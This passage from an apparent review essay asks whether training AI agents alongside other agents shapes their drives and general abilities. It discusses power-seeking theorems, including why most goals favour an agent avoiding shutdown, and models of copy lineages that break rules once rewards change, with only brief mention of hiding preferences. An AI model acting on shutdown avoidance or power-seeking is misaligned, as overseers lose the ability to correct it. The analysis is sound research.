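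They also compared two ways of evolving the reward networks. In one, every agent had its own reward network, which spread if that agent did well. In the other, reward networks formed a separate population, and the five players in each game had different policies but shared one reward network drawn from that population. A policy spread if its own player scored well, but a reward network spread if the five players' combined score was high.

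| Reward network | Matching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | No points in Cleanup, about 400 for the group in Harvest |
| None | Assortative | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent | Assortative | Very high scores in both games |
| Shared by the group | Random | About as high as with assortative matching |

Wang and colleagues studied agents that depended on one another, met at random and evolved their own reward networks. In the game Harvest, these agents did little better than the 400 points a group gets when everyone picks apples as fast as possible, and in Cleanup they failed completely. Wang and colleagues conclude that individual reward networks tend to evolve selfishly under random matching. This is strong evidence against the simple version of the interdependence view, in which needing others is enough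 to make agents care about them.

Assortative matching did not help on its own either. Without a reward network, an agent that cleaned might meet other cleaners, but reinforcement learning still pushed it towards picking apples, because cleaning gave it no reward. Slow selection could favour cooperation only if agents inherited something that changed what the fast learning reinforced.

The shared reward network worked without any measure of cooperativeness. Because all five players used the same network, one that encouraged exploitation would make them exploit one another and lower the group's score. In Alger and Weibull's terms, reward networks were always matched with copies of themselves, although policies were matched at random. But the designers also selected these networks by the group's total score, so concern for the group did not arise from individual success alone.

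The weights that evolved in Cleanup suggest that agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. The pattern in Harvest was more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to stop one another from taking too many apples. Another version calculated the internal reward from the points that agents expected to earn soon, instead of those they had just earned. It learned less reliably, probably because agents first had to learn to predict their own points well.

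As in capture the flag, evolution changed the reward that trained the policies. This does not show that the policies acquired a motivation to help. Wang and colleagues measured scores, equality, fines and how long apples lasted, but did not test whether agents kept helping after the internal reward was removed.

### Concern supplied by the designers

Wang and colleagues also assumed that agents could see exactly how many points the others had received. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed this assumption. Its agents see what others observe and do, but not the rewards others receive. Each agent learns to predict its own reward and uses the same predictor to estimate what it would have earned in another agent's place.

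The method worked in versions of Cleanup and Harvest, and in a game where some agents must pull a lever at a loss to themselves so that others can leave a room. In Cleanup, agents with a built-in dislike of inequality produced more than similar agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received over twice as much. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards still had the highest total, although almost all of the extra went to one agent. The method depends on agents having similar rewards. If one agent likes apples and another likes pears, the first will judge the second's situation by the number of apples.

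Here the designers built in the concern for others, and the agents only had to work out how others were doing. The same is true of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), in which built-in altruism and fairness together improved cooperation. These experiments show that rewarding concern can produce cooperative behaviour, but not that a population would evolve concern by itself.

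*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) ties concern to similarity instead. Each agent's reward includes the rewards of others, weighted by the share of artificial genes they have in common, so exact copies would count each other's rewards in full. For example, two agents might share three genes out of four and play a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the partner does. With a cooperator, it is worth 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25, while defecting is worth 5. With a defector, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 1.75.

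### Copies and the people who match them

AI training can produce far more assortment than animals usually experience, because software agents can be exact copies of one another. Developers also decide which agents meet, and can fill a team with copies of one model, match agents at random or group them by past behaviour. In capture the flag, Jaderberg and colleagues matched agents of similar skill, which would bring cooperative agents together only to the extent that cooperativeness correlated with skill.

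In a small population of distinct agents, there may be no assortment. If 50 agents all have different reward networks, a new variant cannot be paired with a copy of itself until the program has made one. Once there are two copies, random matching gives each one only a 1 in 49 chance that a given partner is the other copy.

Sharing weights isn't enough by itself to produce cooperation. Suppose one network plays both sides of the prisoner's dilemma just described and cooperates half the time. A side that defects earns (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points on average, while a side that cooperates earns (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Reinforcement learning that rewards each side only for its own points will therefore make defection more likely, until both sides defect and earn 1. A program that compared whole networks by their scores against their own copies would instead select one that always cooperates and earns 3. Self-play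 thus meets the condition for *Homo moralis* only if selection acts on the whole network's result. Developers can avoid this problem by giving every member of a team the same reward, as they do with some teams of language models.

It is also easy to make preferences change more slowly than behaviour. Population-based training does this when it evolves rewards, as in capture the flag. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward rule adjusts only the policy, so any concern for others has to develop within the policy because it helps to earn reward.

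Preferences are harder to make visible. Agents usually see one another's behaviour but not their weights, and even the weights don't plainly reveal an agent's preferences. An agent may be able to predict a copy of itself from its own inclinations, but not if further training has changed one of them. Repeated interaction can reveal an agent's preferences, unless the agent is good at hiding them. Heller and Mohlin's result suggests that cooperation will be fragile where deception is easy.

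Even if a population of copies learned to cooperate with each other, people might not benefit. Alger and Weibull find that when individuals can recognise each other's group, the stable degree of morality can be positive within a group and zero between groups. People don't share an AI system's weights, so assortment among copies gives the system no reason to cooperate with people. Interdependence of the kind in the deer hunt could lead an agent to care about people without requiring similarity. But people would have to take part in training, their work would have to make the agent's work more productive, and they would have to notice how much the agent cared about them and respond.

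## The view that other agents make no special difference

On the fourth view, an agent that trains alone on a fixed objective, or in varied enough environments, will acquire the same drives as an agent that trains in a population. Concern for others is useful only where there are others, but resources and freedom of action are useful to a solitary agent too. No single work makes the whole case for this view, which combines theorems about power-seeking with a model of selection among copies of an agent. Not all of the researchers who produced these results draw this conclusion, and most were not comparing populations with solitary agents.

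### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Money is a form of power because it helps with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this idea into a definition. The power of a position is how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals. In symbols,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's position, R is a reward function that stands for a goal, and V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy for that goal would collect from s. E averages over goals, and γ discounts later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already at s and can't change that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

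Suppose a forager stands at a fork. The left path leads to a cave that it can never leave. The right path leads to a clearing, from which it can go to a lake, a meadow or an orchard and settle there for good. The forager plans far ahead, so only where it ends up matters. If we draw each place's reward at random between 0 and 1, the cave is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of the other three places is worth 0.75. The forager therefore has more power in the clearing than in the cave.

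The right path is also the better choice for most goals. To see why, take any goal for which the cave is best, and swap the cave's reward with that of another place:

| Goal | Cave | Lake | Meadow | Orchard | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 | Left |
| Cave and lake swapped | 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 | Right |
| Cave and meadow swapped | 4 | 6 | 9 | 1 | Right |
| Cave and orchard swapped | 1 | 6 | 4 | 9 | Right |

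As long as the four numbers differ, every goal that favours the cave has three counterparts that favour the right path. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among goals, which the path with more options cannot lose.

The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one final state, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favor avoiding the ghost, even though most have nothing to do with the game's usual score. Being switched off is also a final state, so for most goals, an agent that plans far ahead does best to avoid it.

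The result depends on planning ahead, because a forager that cares only about its next step has no reason to prefer a path for where it leads later. The more powerful option is also not always the better one for most goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains an example in which the more powerful of two actions is optimal for only a third of goals. We get the same numbers if a slow road leads to the lake, the meadow and the orchard, while a shortcut leads only to the lake and the meadow. The slow road has a power of 3/4 and the shortcut 2/3. But the slow road is better only when the orchard is the best place, which is the case for one goal in three. For all other goals, the shortcut gets the forager to the best place sooner.

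### From most goals to trained agents

These theorems are about optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, but trained agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that optimality is unnecessary. The decision procedure only has to be retargetable, which means that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to others. For example, a dial with six positions might control Pac-Man's moves. Pac-Man runs into the ghost at position 1 and away from it at the other five. This procedure has no goal and optimises nothing, yet most of its settings keep Pac-Man alive. A procedure that sends Pac-Man into the ghost at every setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

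If n different changes would each redirect the procedure from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one, at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, because developers want to train agents for many different tasks.

But a count of settings doesn't give a probability, because developers don't choose a reward rule at random and may choose one of the few that make an agent accept being switched off. The agent also may not come to want what the reward rule specifies. Turner has since warned, in a note added to an essay by Stavrianos, that treating reward functions as goals can seriously damage people's understanding of AI.

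Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take training into account by considering all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. They call these the training-compatible goal set. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal is to get the coin and an agent whose goal is to reach the end behave identically there, so both goals are in the set. If the designers then move the coin, the agent whose goal is to reach the end ignores the coin and runs to the end.

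Suppose that such an agent reaches an unfamiliar place, where it can either shut down or carry on. Under one possible goal, shutting down earns 50 points once, while the nearby lake earns 2 points a day for effectively 20 days, or 40 in total, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, the lake earns 1,000 points in total and shutting down earns 2, so the agent carries on. Both goals fit the agent's training equally well because neither reward played any part in it. If there are n places to which the agent could keep returning, it would avoid shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with its training, which is 90% when there are nine such places.

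Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. The agent has to learn a goal, and training has to pick that goal at random from the set of goals compatible with training. The world must be finite, and later rewards must count for almost as much as earlier ones. Rewards can't be negative, since an agent that keeps losing reward might prefer to be shut down. Finally, the agent must be unable to return from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

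Picking the goal at random is the most doubtful of these assumptions. It implies that what the agent learned about familiar places has no bearing on new ones. Real networks generalise, so an agent that learned to accept one off switch may well accept another that looks similar. It may also generalise badly, and we cannot tell which will happen by counting goals.

Even if the proof applied to a real agent, it would show that power is an instrumental goal for that agent, not a drive, because the theorems assume the agent already has a goal. Anyone who claims that solitary training produces the same drives must also explain how training could reinforce power-seeking itself.

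### When the task comes after the choice

Training on varied tasks can reinforce choices that keep options open. Suppose a forager has to choose a path each morning before it finds out which of four places has food that day. The right path leads to three of the places and the left path to the other one. If each place is equally likely to have food, the right path leads to food on three days out of four. Training will therefore reinforce taking the right path, although no single day's task requires keeping options open.

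The definition of power averages over goals, and so does training here. If an agent has to act before it knows its task, the average reward it can expect from a position is very close to that position's power. This resembles Ngo's account of how agents acquire a motivation to gather resources, except that changing tasks produce the motivation instead of other agents. Training on changing tasks is still fixed-objective training, as is training in random weather. A program that generates new environments could provide much more variety than four places, also without other agents.

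Reinforcing the right path can still produce a habit, an instrumental goal or a drive. As with hoarding, a drive is useful when the time and effort it saves on thinking outweigh its occasional mistakes. Solitary agents face this trade-off too, so power-seeking can become a drive without a population.

But this argument works only for things that are useful to an agent on its own. No task in a world without other agents rewards the forager for making allies or ruining a rival's harvest. The argument also doesn't show whether a population would produce a stronger or weaker drive than changing tasks do.

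### Copies that share their luck

A second line of support comes from a model in *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), in which many copies of an agent form a lineage but never interact. In each generation, every copy either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment rewards every copy that completes the task in 80% of generations, and every copy that follows the rule in the other 20%. A rewarded copy leaves m copies in the next generation, and an unrewarded copy leaves none.

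A single copy has the best chance if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. Suppose instead that a share f of the copies chooses the task. The lineage then grows by a factor of mf when the environment rewards the task and m(1 − f) when it rewards the rule. Because these factors multiply over time, long-run growth depends on their average logarithm:

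log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), so f = 0.8

If successful copies double and the environment rewards the task in eight generations out of ten, the lineage grows fastest when its copies split between the two choices in the same proportion as the rewards, with 80% choosing the task. Each copy then makes the rewarded choice with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

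| Share of copies choosing the task | A copy's chance of success | Lineage after ten generations, relative to its original size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 74% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

Dividing the copies helps the lineage because they all face the same outcome, as with the lineage that keeps some of its copies aligned as a hedge against crackdowns. If the outcome were determined separately for each copy, the best policy would be to always choose the task, and a large lineage would lose only about a fifth of its members in each generation. If all copies face the same outcome in half of the generations, the best share of copies choosing the task is about 88%.

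Changing what selection acts on therefore changes which disposition spreads, without any social interaction. The copies don't compete with, help or observe one another, and their choices don't affect what the environment rewards. In this respect they resemble the population of agents that each learned an Atari game alone.

### Socialization without a society

Brennan and colleagues also consider a lineage that learns from experience. It counts how often each choice has earned a reward in a given situation, and divides its copies accordingly. In the simplest version, if the situation has come up n times and the environment rewarded the task k times, the share of copies that choose the task is

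(1 + k)/(2 + n)

This share approaches the true frequency of rewards as experience accumulates. When people provide the rewards, Brennan and colleagues call the process socialization. In the model, however, people matter only through how often they give rewards, so a scoring program that rewarded the same choices equally often would socialize the lineage just as well.

Suppose people have rewarded following the rule in each of 100 rounds, and only 1 copy in 102 still breaks it. If developers then move the lineage to a test environment that rewards only the task, half of the copies will break the rule after another 100 rounds. But an evaluator who checks one random copy per round has a better than even chance of catching a violation by the twelfth round. A learner that gives more weight to recent experience is less stable. If it moves a tenth of the way towards the latest result each round,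 at least half of its copies break the rule within seven rounds, however long people had socialized it.

This persistence is not evidence of a motivation, because the lineage keeps learning in the test environment. Its choices are also closer to a habit than to a drive, because they depend only on how often each one earned a reward in that situation, not on how much is at stake.

Experiments with small neural networks show that the result also depends on the training method. One kind of network learned to predict which choice the environment would reward. When its training kept replaying its whole history, it made each choice about as often as that choice was rewarded. Networks that used reinforcement learning to repeat their own rewarded choices instead moved towards always making the choice rewarded more often, which is best for a single copy but can wipe out a lineage. Ordinary reinforcement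 learning and selection among lineages can therefore favour different dispositions even if the agents have the same experience.

Agents trained in a population could thus differ from agents trained alone because of how a program copies them, not because of how they interact. Their interactions may still add something, though, because the model assumes that what the copies do doesn't affect what the environment rewards, which is false for a co-adapting population.

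### When one agent's options are another's

A lone forager that settles at the lake takes nothing from anyone. If two foragers share a lake that can feed only one, whoever settles there first leaves the other with fewer options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that plan far ahead tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking power disempowers others.

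Stavrianos extends the definition of power to games with several players. A player's power is the best result it could get, averaged over its possible goals, given the strategies the other players are using. Stavrianos proves that if the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their powers add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

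Rock-paper-scissors illustrates this. If a win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point, the two players always share 1 point. If both always play rock, each gets half a point but could get 1 by switching to paper. Each therefore has a power of 1, and their powers add up to 2. If both choose at random with equal odds, neither can average more than half a point, so their powers add up to only 1. Each player averages half a point in both cases, but random play removes the chance to exploit the other's mistakes.

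Co-adaptation could make a difference here. If an opponent's policy is frozen on always playing rock, the learner's power stays at 1 forever, whereas an opponent that learns will stop being so easy to exploit. As agents in a competitive population improve, each one's power depends more on what it can deny the others. A solitary agent's environment may also become harder, but nothing in it gains when the agent loses.

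However, power is only partly rivalrous. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up to this work, treats constant-sum games as one extreme and games in which all players receive the same reward as the other. It suggests that when players share the same reward, power is not scarce in the relevant sense. If two foragers share all their food, both benefit when either one reaches the lake.

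Most situations lie in between, and agents can become rivals there even when their goals don't conflict. If one agent wants to build a house and another a bridge, neither objects to the other's goal, but both need timber. Harris ran experiments on this in several simulated environments and concludes that agents whose final goals don't conflict still tend to compete over positions that are useful for reaching those goals. Such competition doesn't require the other agent to learn, since a frozen agent can also use up the timber.

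Other agents also introduce power over someone, a kind of power that doesn't exist in an empty world. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies agents that take this power into account when they choose a policy, and proves that every finite game has an equilibrium among such agents. The proof uses a game in which an adversary sometimes takes over the other players' actions and turns them against one agent. For example, two foragers might bring home 10 berries if one of them carries everything, and 9 if they split the load. If there is a 20% chance that the carrier turns against its partner and keeps what it has, the partner can expect 8 berries when the carrier takes everything. If the partner carries half, it can expect 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 8.1. An agent can therefore benefit from avoiding dependence on others even in a team, which it could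 not learn from a solitary task.

### The same objective in different company

A separate question is whether rivalry changes what agents want or only what they do. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) gave every agent the same built-in objective, empowerment, and varied the other agents around each one. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its own future. Unlike Turner's measure of power, it doesn't refer to a range of goals.

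In the first experiment, two pendulums each had a motor at the hinge, and an elastic tendon connected their tips. Each agent tried to maximise its empowerment, meaning its influence over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could end up upright. Each agent then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would have, but both kept some. Shah and colleagues also made one agent maximise its partner's empowerment instead of its own. The partner could then get upright in many cases where it otherwise failed.

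The second experiment used a simulated flock of 125 agents that tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. With no other objective, the flock soon headed the same way, and each agent lost most of its influence over its own heading. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, even though nobody had rewarded the agents for forming groups.

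All the agents had the same objective, although an observer might describe the strong pendulum as domineering and the evenly matched pair as cooperative. The differences in behaviour came from the agents' relative strength and how they were connected. This supports the fourth view on one point, because the presence of other agents can transform an agent's behaviour while its objective stays the same. It isn't evidence about how agents acquire objectives, since the designers supplied the wish for influence and the agents calculated their actions without training.

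The fourth view is therefore plausible for a general drive to gather resources or keep options open, but much weaker for motivations about other agents. If only the general drive matters, an agent that trained alone should start competing for the lake once it understands that a newcomer could take it, and should lose interest in the newcomer when there is room for both. But an agent that had learned to want control over others would keep trying to control the newcomer even if it had a lake to itself.

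## Does co-adaptation make abilities and drives more general?

An agent has a general skill if it can bring about some outcome in many unfamiliar settings when it has a reason to. It has a general drive if it tries to bring about that outcome in many settings even when the task gives it no reason to. An agent can have either without the other. For example, someone who can build a shed anywhere may do it only when paid, and someone who puts up sheds wherever they go, needed or not, may build them badly.

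Experimenters measure an ability by rewarding the outcome and a drive by taking the reward away. The experiments that come closest to comparing training in a population with training on a fixed task nearly all measure abilities. They provide good evidence on whether training with other agents makes abilities more general, but only a few incidental observations about drives.

### Forts, ramps and box surfing

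The best-known of these experiments is OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Small teams of hiders and seekers played in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, but they got no reward for touching a box or a ramp. At the start of each round, the seekers could not move and neither team received any reward. After that, at each step, the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite.

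The agents went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased hiders, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million rounds, hiders pushed boxes together into forts and locked them.
3. About 75 million rounds later, seekers learned to push ramps up to the forts and climb in.
4. After another 10 million, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building.
5. After about 380 million rounds in total, seekers exploited a quirk of the simulated physics. They climbed a locked ramp onto a loose box and rode the box to the fort.
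6. Hiders locked all the spare boxes before they built anything.

Each strategy was useful because of the previous one, which makes this an example of an autocurriculum. The hiders would have had no reason to lock up ramps if the seekers had never learned to climb them.

Baker and colleagues compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents driven by curiosity, which got a bonus for reaching situations they had rarely seen. When the bonus depended only on where the boxes were, the curious agents moved boxes around without any obvious purpose. They did even less of interest with the objects when the bonus depended on everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. OpenAI concluded that competition would be a more scalable way to teach skills that matter to people.

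The curious agents in this comparison had no opponents, but they also had a different objective. A fort doesn't help an agent that is rewarded only for seeing new arrangements of boxes. Isolating the effect of co-adaptation would have required a hider with the ordinary hide-and-seek reward and seekers whose policies were frozen, or a lone agent hiding from searchlights that a program made harder to avoid.

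### What the hiders could do elsewhere

Baker and colleagues also trained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks and compared them with agents first trained with a curiosity reward and agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did better on three tasks, such as locking boxes in a particular order and placing boxes on marked sites. They did no better at counting objects and were slower to learn to build a shelter around a cylinder, even though they had built forts over hundreds of millions of rounds of hide-and-seek.

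In a further comparison, a policy saved before the agents had started using tools did as well as later ones on the tasks that involved moving objects. This suggests that the later arms race over forts and ramps added little that the agents could use elsewhere. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' skills were entangled with the game in which they had learned them, and that more varied environments might produce skills that transfer better.

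### Would a hider build without seekers?

The hiders built their forts while the seekers could not move, and building earned no reward during that time. This doesn't show that they valued forts, because the reward came a few moments later, and they may have been building out of habit or to hide.

To take the payoff away, an experimenter would have to remove the seekers permanently, make sure the hiders knew they were gone, and reward something else, such as gathering food. If the hiders still walled themselves in, using objects they had never used before, that would be evidence of a drive. Hiders with a drive to own boxes would instead collect and lock more boxes than any fort needs, even with nobody to hide from.

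In this game, it is especially hard to make sure that hiders can tell when there are no seekers. Their policies received no information about anything out of sight, so having no seekers in the arena would look the same to them as having seekers round the corner. A hider that built a fort in an arena without seekers might just be guarding against seekers it couldn't see.

Baker and colleagues did not run a test of this kind, because each of the five new tasks had its own reward and the agents kept learning. Their results show how easily training could adapt old skills to new tasks. The agents' slow start on shelter-building is not evidence against a drive to shelter themselves, because an agent that wanted to wall itself in might surround itself with boxes it needed for the cylinder.

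### Hundreds of thousands of games

Two years later, DeepMind varied the task as well as the opponents. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) trained agents in a simulated world called XLand, where each task combines a landscape, a goal for every player, and the policies of the other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere, or to put a black pyramid near a yellow sphere while the opponent is out of sight. Each agent could see its own goal, but not the other players' goals or its own reward.

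Training covered 700,000 different games. A program filtered the tasks for each agent, rejecting those the agent already did well on, those on which the agent did no better than a player making random moves, and those on which random moves were good enough.

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 1,678 new combinations of landscape and game, each with seven different sets of other players. It earned some reward on 95% of these tasks, and people could not have solved the rest either. This is a low bar, because the agent needed a reward on only one step out of 900. They also tested it on hand-designed tasks, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which were not among the training games. On a selection of these tasks, it scored at least 39% of the best possible total without further training, and at least 77% after 30 minutes of practice. An agent trained from scratch for the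 same time scored about 9%.

### What the other players contributed

Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the training method to find out what made the difference, measuring the score on the harder tasks each time. The score fell by about 20% without population-based training, and by about 65% when they stopped adjusting the tasks to the agent but kept everything else.

The first figure does not measure the contribution of a co-adapting population, because the members of the population never played one another. Population-based training tuned the task filter and the learning settings. The agents trained with a player that did nothing, a player that moved at random, and the best agents of earlier generations. All of these players had frozen policies, so each generation adapted to earlier agents that could not adapt in return.

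The second figure is evidence that well-chosen tasks matter, though the other players may account for part of it. As the agents improved, the filter gave them stronger opponents and more competitive games. No version of the experiment removed the other players or replaced them with players that were still learning, so the results cannot separate the effect of the other players from that of the varied landscapes and goals.

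XLand also produced what looked like an arms race between versions of an agent that had never trained against one another. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of the final agent during training and had them play each other at hide-and-seek. For a while hiding kept improving while an early version remained the best seeker, then seeking improved while hiding stalled, and this switch happened several times. Hide-and-seek was not one of the training games, and Stooke and colleagues think the agent picked up the new strategies in other parts of XLand. Alternating progress by two sides is therefore not enough to show that each side's learning drove the other's.

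### An agent that learned to adapt alone

The successor to these agents provides better evidence that an agent can become general without training alongside other agents. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand with rules that the agent often had to discover for itself. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The agent attempted each task several times. Its network did not change between attempts, but the agent could remember earlier ones, so it had to learn how to experiment.

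One version of the agent trained alone, on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. It did better with more attempts on more than 80% of new tasks, and on 30 hand-designed tasks it improved about as quickly as human players. Training on tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked much better than training on random ones, and a pool of 25 billion tasks worked better than one of 200 million. The agent learned to work out unfamiliar tasks by experiment, a skill about as general as any in these studies, without meeting another learner.

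Another version trained on a mixture of solitary tasks and two-player cooperative tasks, with earlier copies of itself as partners. It improved with more attempts on almost 90% of its new tasks. But this version also had a larger network, trained for fewer steps and faced different tests, so the difference between 80% and 90% does not show that partners helped. The team warns against comparing results across its experiments.

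Training with partners did teach the agent a new kind of skill, dividing work with others, which a solitary agent has no opportunity to learn. On cooperative tasks that a single player could also solve, two copies of the agent did far better than one copy with a partner that moved at random. The two copies found ways to divide the work during the test, for instance by passing objects over a wall.

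### Behaviour that the goal did not ask for

XLand provides less evidence about drives than about abilities, because the designers gave the agents a goal for every task. Pursuing whatever goal they were given required general skills, but evidence of a drive would have to come from things the agents do regardless of their goal.

Stooke and colleagues describe several behaviors that might reflect more general abilities or drives. Their agent sought out other players to see what they were doing, and tagged anyone holding an object that mattered to its own goal, whatever that player intended. When it could not reach a high platform, it threw objects around until a slab landed where it could serve as a ramp. The agent may have been looking for a way up, or it may just have learned to move objects around when stuck.

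The closest thing to a measurement of a drive is a test of conflict avoidance. An agent had to move either of two spheres to a particular floor, while another player wanted one of the spheres somewhere else. The spheres were equally far away, so the only reason to choose one over the other was to stay out of the other player's way. Versions of the agent from later in training avoided the conflict more often, although this did not necessarily increase their average reward in this game.

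The agent kept avoiding conflict in a new game where doing so earned nothing, which looks like a drive but could also be a way to protect its score. It could not see its reward and had never played this game, so it may have expected to lose points in a contest, as it often had before. Avoiding conflict may also have been useful against strong players, because early versions that did not avoid it scored less and less as their opponents improved. To rule out an instrumental goal, experimenters would have to make it clear to the agent that a contest was harmless.

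In another test, Stooke and colleagues changed the agent's goal partway through a task. The agent did almost as well as one whose memory they had wiped at that moment, so the old goal had no noticeable effect on its performance. This is evidence that the agent doesn't keep pursuing an old goal after being given a new one, but the test could not detect a drive that accompanied every goal, because wiping the agent's memory would not remove such a drive.

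Another of the agent's failures bears on whether it had a drive to keep its options open, as theorems about power-seeking might lead us to expect. When its target lay beyond a chasm, the agent fell in and could not get out. It had been able to escape from every place in its training, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that it had learned to assume it could not be trapped. The agent may have had no general wish to avoid dead ends, or it may have had one but not recognised the chasm as a dead end. Either way, it had not learned caution that worked in this unfamiliar place, despite training on 700,000 games with other players.

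### Language models that play themselves

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to language models, which start with far more general knowledge than any XLand agent. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on three zero-sum games for two players: tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker, and a simple negotiation. One network played both sides.

They then tested the models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge that were not part of this training. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

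| Model | Average score before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The other two, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained 2 points or less. So self-play may have drawn out abilities that other training also draws out.

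Liu and colleagues traced some of the improvement to ways of thinking that the models used in both games and mathematics. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72% of the games examined and 71% of the mathematical solutions. Calculating expected values, which is essential in poker, carried over less well, appearing in 78% of games but 28% of solutions.

SPIRAL also compares training against an opponent that learns with training against one that does not, a comparison missing from hide-and-seek and XLand. Performance collapsed when the model trained against an opponent that moved at random. Training against a fixed language model, either Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped at first, but the gains levelled off and stayed smaller than those from self-play. The model that trained against Gemini won none of its games early on and 62.5% by the end, while the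 self-play model kept winning about half its games against a slightly older version of itself.

Liu and colleagues take the rising win rate as a sign that the model was exploiting a static opponent instead of learning to reason. The win rate alone does not show this, since a model that was getting better at the games would also win more often. The levelling-off on the reasoning tests is stronger evidence. But self-play supplied both a long series of different opponents and opponents that responded to the learner. Researchers could separate the effects of variety and responsiveness by recording the opponents from one self-play run and training a second model against them in the same order. These opponents would change just as much, but not in response to the second model.

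SPIRAL thus supports the claim that a changing opponent can improve general skills more than a fixed one. However, it does not compare self-play with single-player puzzles that get harder at the right pace, and after the XLand results, well-paced difficulty is the obvious rival explanation. The gains from self-play also began to level off with enough training.

All of these results concern what the models could do when given a problem. Liu and colleagues did not investigate whether training a model to beat opponents made it keener to win or more inclined to see a partner as a rival. Later work on self-improving language models has also focused on capabilities. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues propose evaluating the model's capabilities, the reliability of its feedback, and the quality of the tasks it learns from, but not its motivations.

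### Living beside an expert

An agent could also become more general by watching other agents and learning from what they do. People learn much of what they know this way, and it might spread skills through a population of agents. But Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning agents mostly fail to learn from others, even when they can see an expert in their environment.

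The reason lies in how these agents learn. Suppose that an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal behind it, and that it earns a reward only at the goal. A common method changes the network in proportion to

Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Rₜ

where sₜ is what the agent sees at time t, aₜ is what it does, and Rₜ is the reward that it goes on to collect. The gradient ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change to the network that would make that action more likely. A novice may watch an expert open the door, but if the novice doesn't reach the goal in that round, every Rₜ is zero. The whole sum is then zero, and the network stays exactly as it was.

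Ndousse and colleagues made three changes. They trained novices to predict what they would see next, so that the novices could learn from their prediction errors when a door opened, even without a reward. They designed a world where agents had to visit identical-looking tiles in the right order and were penalized for each mistake, so an agent exploring alone would accumulate penalties. They also alternated training beside experts with training alone, so that the novices would not depend on having experts present.

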